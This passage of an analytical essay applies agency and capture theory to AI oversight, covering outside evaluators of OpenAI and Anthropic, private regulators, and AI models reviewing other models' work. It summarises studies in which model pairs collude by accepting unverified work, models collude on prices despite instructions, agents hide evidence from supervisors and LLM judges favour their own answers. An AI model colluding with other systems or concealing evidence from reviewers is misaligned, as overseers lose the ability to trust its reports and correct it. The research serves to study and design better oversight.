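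Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Some delay is sensible, because publishing an unrepaired security flaw could do harm. But if the length of the delay is negotiable rather than fixed, the evaluator can offer the developer extra time as a favour in exchange for something else.

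### What employees can say

An evaluator needs some information that only the company's staff know. Apollo Research may not publish what it learns in conversations with OpenAI's staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. When Apollo can't do so, OpenAI decides whether an employee's remark can be published as evidence. If OpenAI declines to confirm the remark, Apollo may report that it declined.

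Employees also have to contact the evaluator first. NPR reports that Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone not on a pre-approved list. This protects trade secrets, but it also lets OpenAI learn who wanted to talk. Chassang and Padró i Miquel's scheme protects an employee by hiding whether she complained, but here the company would know about her complaint before she had finished making it.

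Fear of retaliation can keep people quiet even when it is not well founded. In autumn 2026 OpenAI parted with three researchers who, it said, had broken its rules on sensitive information (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*). Karl Koch, who helps AI whistle-blowers, argues in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026) that the dismissals show the danger of self-policing. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, argues more narrowly that, for now, the companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents.

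The dismissals do not prove that OpenAI punished anyone for raising a safety problem, since a company that protected its secrets fairly would also dismiss people who broke the rules. But other employees cannot easily tell which kind of company they work for, and a confidential channel to the assessors would let them report problems without having to guess.

### Dependence and collusion

METR's record is the best available evidence on whether an evaluator that depends on a developer for access will still criticise that developer. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, and found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this conclusion. Among other faults, Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low,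 based on other evidence, including its own tests.

METR went further in its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

The same work showed that Anthropic had told METR something different from what it told the public. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the public version of the report said that AI had made the company's research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a best estimate just below two and said the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

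An evaluator that sold its silence would be unlikely to have published these findings. But they are not conclusive, because METR accepted Anthropic's main conclusion in both reviews, so the company's stake was modest. A harder test would be a finding that would stop the release of a profitable model if published. METR may well have been right to agree with Anthropic, in which case it has not yet had to choose whether to publish such a finding.

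Dependence on access is therefore not proof of collusion. To show collusion, researchers would need evidence that the evaluator knew something, kept it back and could expect to gain from doing so. Several kinds of record would help:

- **Redactions.** An independent reader with permission to see the full reports could check whether the cuts fall on secret material or on unfavourable material.
- **Requests for access.** Transluce has promised to publish what it asked for and what OpenAI declined. If refusals became more common after critical reports, that would point to pressure.
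- **Renewals and hiring.** A company that rewards leniency should invite back, employ or buy its milder evaluators more often than its harsher ones.
- **Second opinions.** Another evaluator could examine the same model without seeing the first report, much as engineering colleges re-measured pollution in Gujarat.

Even if developers invited evaluators back only when their reports were mild, the pattern could have an innocent explanation, since a safe company would receive mild reports and have no reason to fear another visit. A government or foundation could avoid this problem by randomly assigning evaluators to models, and by randomly choosing whether the developer or someone else decides if an evaluator returns. With so few developers and qualified evaluators, such an experiment would take years to produce a clear result.

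Most of the complaints about OpenAI's programme concern assessors' lack of information rather than collusion. An assessor who cannot read internal messages or speak freely to staff may never discover a problem, like the FAA office that never heard about the redesign of MCAS. In both cases, the remedy is a right to information and penalties for companies that withhold it.

The European Commission has these powers, but it depends on others for expertise because few people outside the developers know how to examine the most capable models. If it appoints experts from organisations like METR or Apollo Research, they may also be hoping for an invitation from the company they are examining. The Commission could employ more experts itself, and Agrell and Gautier's model suggests that this would improve the information developers give it, even if those experts rarely ran tests.

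The American framework carries a different danger because the government can take a model off the market under criteria that outsiders cannot see. It could use that power to go easy on a favoured company or threaten an unpopular one. The Information reported in November 2026 that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. This does not show that officials have done either, but companies and Congress could not easily tell if they had. Published criteria would make both abuses harder.

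### Research on capture and auditing

Published research on capture in AI policy has mostly studied how rules are made, which comes before inspection. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on AI policy. Fifteen named agenda-setting as a channel of industry influence, and nine named information management, the channel closest to agency theory. These counts reflect what the experts believe and don't measure how often each kind of influence occurs.

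*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes grading audits by how much confidence they justify, from short examinations of a single system to continuous checks that could withstand deception by the company. The grade would let readers tell a six-week visit from a full audit.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends that evaluators test specific safety claims. At OpenAI, Apollo will test four, including the claims that training did not encourage models to subvert controls and that no model has tried to do so during internal use. Fixing the list in advance makes omissions easier to notice, because the evaluator has to report on every claim or admit that it could not assess it. But dangers nobody thought to list go unexamined, and Cotra points out that companies do not yet make standardised claims that an outsider could cleanly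 verify.

### Licensed private regulators

Some researchers would turn private evaluators into regulators. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose that governments set the outcomes they want and license private regulators to achieve them. Each developer would have to buy one regulator's services. Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) would make participation voluntary and offer developers protection from some lawsuits in return. SB 813, a California bill introduced in 2025, followed a similar plan.

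Supporters expect private regulators to hire better experts and adapt faster than a government agency. One objection is that developers would choose the most lenient regulator, as plants in Gujarat chose their auditors. The government would have to watch the regulators and take away the licences of those that were lenient with their clients.

This threat works only if the licence is worth enough to the regulator. Suppose a developer would save 6 under a lenient regulator and would pay the regulator all of it in higher fees. If the government catches leniency 10% of the time, the regulator will stay strict only if losing its licence would cost it at least 60. The same calculation determined the inspectors' wage in Ortner and Chassang's model.

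Competition makes the problem worse. If many regulators compete for clients, their profits shrink and a licence might be worth only 20, so the government would have to catch leniency 30% of the time. It could limit the number of licences to keep them valuable, but it would lose some of the competition that was supposed to make private regulators better than an agency. If only two or three regulators were left, the government might also hesitate to close one.

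The government could avoid much of this collusion by assigning private regulators to developers and paying the regulators from a levy on the industry. Developers could then no longer choose a lenient regulator, though they could still offer regulators jobs. Officials would still need enough expertise to recognise a lenient report, and the shortage of that expertise was a main reason for turning to private regulators.

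## When the supervised party is an AI system

Outside evaluators examine a developer's models for a few weeks or months. Companies that use AI systems also need someone to check the everyday work. An engineer reads the code that a model has written, or a second model grades it before anyone runs it. In the theory's terms, the AI system is the agent, the engineer or the grading model is the supervisor, and the company that relies on the code is the principal. (Computer scientists call any AI system that acts on its own an "agent", even when it supervises others. Economists do not.)

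Researchers have already applied parts of agency theory to AI. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) recommends using the economic theory of principals and agents and the common law of agency to analyse AI systems that act on people's behalf. In *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) review human institutions' measures against collusion, from fines to staff rotation, and suggest an AI counterpart for each. One suggestion is a separate AI overseer, which they describe as having no stake in the reward that the other systems pursue, but capture theory starts from doubt that a supervisor is disinterested in this way.

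The experiments described below are published. The use of Laffont and Tirole's model, the division into three failures, and the arithmetic are inferences from the theory.

### What the parts of the model could stand for

Suppose a company has an AI system write software, and a reviewer decides whether the code passes.

| Part of the model | Possible counterpart | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Information rent | Careless work that still passes, or a higher training score than the work deserves | Inference |
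| Reward for reporting | A higher score for an AI reviewer, or a bonus for a human one, when a reported fault proves real | Idowu and colleagues propose rewards for AI systems that report collusion |
| Bribe | For a person, finished work and less to read; for an AI reviewer, anything that raises its own score | Inference |
| Transfer cost | The risk that records expose the favour, and limits on what the two can send each other | Inference |
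| Hard evidence | A test that anyone can rerun, or a log that the system cannot edit | Idowu and colleagues recommend detailed logs; calling them hard evidence is an inference |
| Soft information | The system's own summary of what it did | Inference |

The rent is the least certain part of the comparison. A model can't spend a rent the way a firm's owners spend profit, but training makes behavior that earned a high score more common, so an undeserved score can have an effect like that of profit even if the model has no wants. Sometimes the rent goes to the developer, because customers pay for work that a better-informed buyer would refuse. In that case the developer is the real agent, and the model is part of its technology.

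The transfer cost could be very low, for example if a company scores both the writing model and the reviewing model on how many jobs pass review. The reviewer then scores higher by staying silent about problems, even though nobody has sent it anything, because the company's scoring rule in effect acts as the side contract.

Whether a record counts as hard evidence depends on who controls it. A log that the system can edit is soft evidence, however detailed it is. The reasoning a model writes before it answers is a borderline case. It may contain things the final answer leaves out, but the model is still its only author.

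Penalties are harder than rewards to carry over from firms to AI systems. A regulated firm stays the same firm after a fine, but Idowu and colleagues point out that developers can copy, reset or slightly modify a model at almost no cost, so a ban on "Model A" may not cover "Model A.1". They also note that it can be hard to establish which system, or which part of its training, caused a collusive result.

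### Three reasons for a clean report

Suppose the code contains a serious fault and the reviewer reports no problems. The reviewer may have found the fault and gained by keeping quiet (*exchange*). It may have seen only the system's summary, which left out a failed test (*withheld information*). Or it may have seen everything but made the same mistake as the system because the two are similar models (*shared error*).

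The company receives the same report in all three cases, but only the case involving an exchange counts as collusion in agency theory. The other two also have human precedents. The FAA office never learned of the MCAS redesign, and some officials share the outlook of the industry they regulate.

| Remedy | Exchange | Withheld information | Shared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward the reviewer for faults that prove real | Works if the reward exceeds what silence is worth | Works only if the reviewer can look for evidence itself | Fails, because the reviewer does not recognise the fault |
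| Stop scoring the reviewer on how much work passes | Removes one gain from silence | No effect | No effect |
| Replace the reviewer regularly | Works if the deal depends on a particular partner | No effect | Works only if the new reviewer makes different mistakes |
| Give the reviewer complete records that the system cannot edit | Helps others check the reviewer | Works | No effect by itself |
| Add a reviewer based on a different model | Works if the two cannot coordinate | Fails if both read the same summary | Works as far as their errors differ |

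*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) recommends that a supervising component run on a different model from the system it supervises, to reduce both self-preference and collusion between copies. Another reason to use a different model is that a copy may know the system too well. In Faure-Grimaud and colleagues' theoretical model, a perfectly informed supervisor is useless to the principal. But a different model will do no better than a copy if both can see only the system's summary.

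A company could plant faults to find out why its reviewer misses problems. If the reviewer misses a planted fault when it has the full record and nothing to gain from silence, the problem is error, and comparing several models would show whether they share it. If it finds the fault in the full record but not in the system's summary, the company should fix the flow of information to the reviewer. If it reports the fault only when its own score does not depend on the result, the score gives it a reason to keep quiet.

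### Evidence that never arrives

In the example used earlier for Laffont and Tirole's model, the supervisor finds evidence half the time. Suppose the agent is now an AI system that keeps its own records and can reduce that chance to 0.1, whether it is efficient or not. The principal knows this and adjusts the contract. The condition for the best effort, with p = 0.1, becomes

0.9 × 1/2 × 4/3 × (1 − e) = 1/3 × 0.4 × (0.45 + 0.025),

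which gives an effort of about 0.89.

| | Evidence half the time | Evidence one time in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Effort of an inefficient agent when there is no evidence | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Rent of an efficient agent when there is no evidence | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Expected rent of an efficient agent | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| Supervisor's reward for evidence of efficiency | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Principal's loss (0.050 with no supervisor) | 0.036 | 0.047 |

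The efficient agent's expected rent nearly doubles, mainly because the agent now keeps the rent nine times out of ten. Under the old contract, that change alone would raise its expected rent to 0.9 × 0.26, or about 0.23. The rest of the increase comes from the stronger incentives that a principal offers when its supervisor is poorly informed.

An efficient agent gains about 0.12 per job by hiding the evidence, and it can do this without a partner. Bribing the supervisor would have been a poor alternative, because matching the supervisor's reward would have used up the agent's entire rent.

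The supervisor loses about four fifths of its value to the principal. A larger reward would not restore it. If the principal paid 1 instead of 0.14, the supervisor would still have evidence only one time in ten and would cost more each time. A reward can help only when the supervisor has another source of evidence. Records outside the system's control that brought the chance of evidence back to 0.5 would be worth 0.011 per job to the principal, roughly 1% of what an efficient agent spends on the job.

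The principal recovers a little if only efficient agents hide their evidence. An empty report then raises the probability that the agent is efficient from 50% to 64%. The principal responds by cutting the effort it asks for to 0.81, which lowers the efficient agent's expected rent to 0.22. An inefficient agent with nothing to hide gets a worse contract because efficient agents hide their evidence.

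*Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) makes the same point without the arithmetic. A principal normally monitors an agent to learn what it is doing, and a system that deceives its principal undermines that monitoring. *Institutional AI* (2026) concludes that oversight should not depend on a system reporting its own conduct faithfully. Human reviewers may accept the system's account anyway because it saves them work, much as Agrell and Gautier's regulator accepts the firm's free study.

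Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, tested what happens when reviewers cannot get the evidence they need. Two copies of a model each checked a computer program and then judged the other's work, so each was both supervisor and supervised party. The rule allowed them to accept only after seeing the other's complete log. The logs ran from 2,000 to 24,000 characters, but the pair could exchange just two rounds of 200-character messages, so only rejection obeyed the rule. Each model earned ten points for a verdict that matched whether the other had done its task correctly, so accepting usually earned more points than rejecting.

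Cahyono counted a round as collusive if both members of a pair accepted. For each of three models, he took 15 pairs that had already colluded twice and continued each pair's history under different conditions.

| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, and the pair is told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Reward continues, with an unexplained 10-point penalty for accepting without the log | 66% | 100% | 98% |
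| The same penalty, with a message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward stops, and both models lose their memory | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The figures are the share of later rounds in which both models accepted. Pairs that never received the reward never colluded, so the reward started the collusion, but removing the reward did not reliably stop it.

Replacing one partner, the remedy Tirole expected organisations to use, had mixed results. When the reward had stopped, the newcomer always rejected unverified work, but the remaining model still accepted it in 73%, 99% and 56% of its verdicts. When the reward continued, newcomers learned to accept unverified work too. Even when the newcomer was a different model, collusion formed again within five rounds in 69 of 90 runs.

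Giving the reviewers the evidence worked much better. When Cahyono removed the limit on messages and made one partner's work faulty, reviewers that had been accepting summaries accepted the faulty work in 0, 0 and 2 of 45 cases.

This looks much more like missing information than exchange, since the points came from the operator and neither model gave the other any. The experimenters, not the models, made the channel too narrow, so the experiment does not show that an AI system will hide evidence to earn a rent. It also covers one kind of task and only pairs that had started to collude within ten rounds, which probably makes the habit look more persistent than it is on average. Still, the operator in this game would have gained nothing by adjusting the points, and solved the problem by letting reviewers see the logs.

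### Judges that make the same mistakes

Companies and researchers increasingly use one model to grade another. Experiments on these judges concern supervisors directly, and they involve no payment.

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models from four developers answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, with the authorship hidden. To separate favouritism from quality, the researchers compared the rank each answer received from its own model with the average rank it received from the other seven.

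All eight judges favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest bias, at 2.94 places, and Qwen 3.8 27B the smallest, at 0.32. The Qwen models usually ranked their own answers near the bottom, but still higher than the other judges did. A company that only counted how often each judge ranked its own answer first would have missed this bias.

The bias appeared even though the authors' names were hidden, so hiding them is no remedy. When Ansari and colleagues revealed the names for 200 questions, the bias fell slightly, by 0.09 places. Removing the list of grading criteria made no clear difference. The bias was smaller in simulated consultations with patients, between 0.53 and 0.62 places.

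Judges also ranked answers from their own developer's models 1.27 places higher than other judges did, but this average includes the judges' own answers, so it does not prove that they favour other models from the same developer. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) offers some separate evidence from models that handle both images and text. Among models built on Qwen, the judge showed a preference for the author model in nine of twelve judge-and-author pairs.

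A model that prefers its own answers may be right to do so. Doctors had not finished reviewing the answers in Ansari and colleagues' study, so we don't know whether a model judged its own answers more accurately than its seven rivals did. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) used questions with known answers. Nine judges decided, without seeing the answer key, whether the written answers of 39 models were correct.

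Their measure of similarity builds on a simple one, which asks how often two models are right or wrong together beyond what chance would produce:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right in 81% of cases and both wrong in 1%, so they agree 82% of the time by chance. If two models with the same accuracy agree 91% of the time, they exceed chance by 9 percentage points out of a possible 18, which gives a similarity of 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined this measure by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement and by using the probability a model gives to each option.

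Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84. In one case, a large Qwen judge rated a small Qwen model correct 71% of the time and a large Llama model 67%, although the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%). Accuracy explained only part of the overall pattern. After the researchers controlled for it, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

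Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable. The models they tested date from early 2025 or before, so the exact figures are old. If the trend has continued, shared error is the only one of the three failures that gets worse simply because the supervisor and the agent both improve.

Using judges from several developers helps less than one would hope. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reports Kohli's finding that nine leading judges from seven model families were worth only about two independent votes. By the usual formula, nine judges whose errors have a correlation of ρ are worth 9/(1 + 8ρ) votes, so two votes imply a correlation of about 0.44. If two judges each miss one fault in ten and their errors are independent, both miss the same fault one time in a hundred. With a correlation of 0.44, both miss it about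 one time in twenty.

Other tasks show the same pattern. On 568 forecasting questions, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the errors of three models from different developers had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a different kind of AI judge, including for the higher-priced models.

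Shared error is a particular problem for schemes that pay supervisors to agree. In Baliga's scheme and in Ichihashi and colleagues' chains of monitors, a matching answer earns payment, so two similar models could be paid for making the same mistake. A principal would need some answers from a source that fails differently, such as a test with a known result or an expert in the subject.

### Do AI systems make deals?

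Most experiments on collusion between AI systems cast them as rival sellers, who are equals. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes work by Fish and colleagues in which language models came to set prices above the competitive level without being told to collude, partly because they behaved as if a price cut would bring retaliation. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1 models tended to collude even when instructed not to.

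Collusion between AI sellers depends on their number and variety. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), models instructed to value future profits charged 22% above the competitive price with two sellers, 36% with three, 11% with four and 3% with five. Mixing language models with a simpler kind of learning program kept prices near the competitive level. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), sellers colluded more when they could send each other messages, and regulatory oversight could curb this unless the sellers were under time pressure.

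These results suggest that AI systems can sustain an arrangement that no court enforces, which removes one reason to doubt that they could collude with a supervisor. But the results are not evidence about supervisors. A seller helps its rival by keeping prices high, while a supervisor helps the agent by hiding information from a principal, who can change what the supervisor and the agent are paid.

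*Breaking the Secret* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested paying AI systems to report collusion, again among equals. Ten simulated robots, each run by a language model, chose tasks worth 100 each. Between two and five of them could collude, for example by blocking the others' way. Every robot had to pay a deposit, and the first to report its partners received their deposits. With a deposit of 1,000, a robot in a colluding group of five could earn 4,000 by reporting the other four.

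With no deposit, all the models colluded. In the setting with the least randomness, collusion fell to zero at a deposit of 1,000 for Gemini and 2,000 for DeepSeek. The scheme also relied on anonymity. Removing it at a deposit of 1,000 raised DeepSeek's collusion rate from 63% to 85%. Punishment without a reward for reporting worked badly, with DeepSeek still colluding 53% of the time at a deposit of 4,000.

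The scheme assumes an honest manager who can verify each report, so it excludes the corruptible supervisor that capture theory studies. It is also sensitive to the manager's mistakes. A robot that falsely accuses four others gains 4,000 if the manager believes it and loses its 1,000 deposit otherwise, so lying is profitable on average if the manager believes more than 20% of false reports. Liu and colleagues assume that the manager almost never believes a false report, because the manager checks whether the accused robots behave as the report predicts.

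Wang (2026), in *Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment*, comes closest to testing exchange with a supervisor. Nine models each acted for a human auditor and estimated a figure in a fictional company's accounts. The company's documents supported only half of what its managers claimed. After each model gave its estimate, someone objected without offering new evidence.

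When the company's finance chief objected and wanted a lower estimate, the models gave way in only 2 of 371 trials. In other trials, the finance chief also mentioned that the company would soon be hiring and that the auditor would have a good chance "if this audit goes well". The firm De Chiara and Schwarz describe leaves this job offer unspoken. The models referred the matter to a senior colleague in 611 of 742 trials with the job offer, compared with 40 when the finance chief added an irrelevant remark about moving offices.

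The models were less consistent when the pressure came from their own side. Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.8 27B lowered their estimates almost every time the partner in charge of the audit asked. When the partner hinted at a promotion, the three GPT-6 models referred the matter upwards in 72% of trials, but the three Claude models did so in only 3%.

These results are reassuring about bribery, but the supervised party was a company and the job was for the human auditor, not the model. The hint was also very crude, and professional rules already treat job offers from a client as a threat. Wang points out that the models behaved alike where such rules are explicit but differed where the rules leave room for judgement.

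None of these experiments combines an AI system with something to hide, a reviewer that can prove it and profit from silence, and a principal that varies the reviewer's reward. Detection cannot yet make up for the missing experiment, because Mohsin and Rahman (2026) found in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* that published success rates for detecting collusion between models are overstated.

### If a model does not care about pay

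A firm weighs a bribe against its rent because its owners keep the difference. AI systems may not make this comparison. A job offer made Wang's models more cautious, and Cahyono's models carried on after their reward had stopped. A theory for calculating the exact reward needed to outbid a bribe seems poorly suited to predicting such behaviour.

Models do respond to incentives, though not in the proportions the theory assumes. Liu and colleagues' robots colluded less as the deposit rose. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026), a Grok model playing a game with a manager cooperated 16% of the time at first and 100% once the manager could punish it. That game tests whether subordinates obey a manager, not whether the manager can be bribed.

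Rewards during training may affect an AI reviewer more than offers made later. Idowu and colleagues describe a simulation by Chica and colleagues in which a penalty built into the learning rule of simple pricing programs nearly eliminated their collusion. Cahyono's penalty was only a lower score shown in the conversation, and it did not change the model itself. The two experiments used very different systems, so the comparison is only suggestive. If training rewards do matter more, a company should worry more about what its reviewer was rewarded for in training than about what it might be offered later.

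The reply's stronger point is that two of the three failures need no bargaining. Even if neither model responds to pay, a reviewer can miss a fault because it receives only a summary or because it makes the same mistakes as the system it reviews. The theory is still useful here for examining what the supervisor could have known and whether it could have proved it.

The objection has more force for exchange. Nobody has measured a transfer cost for an AI system, so nobody can calculate the right reward for an AI reviewer as one can for the official in the example. Guarding against an incorruptible reviewer also leaves the principal worse off, by 0.011 if there is evidence half the time. Trusting a reviewer that sells its silence for a token bribe loses the principal about 0.012. These losses are nearly equal, so in this example the precaution is worth taking if the reviewer is about as likely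 as not to be corruptible.
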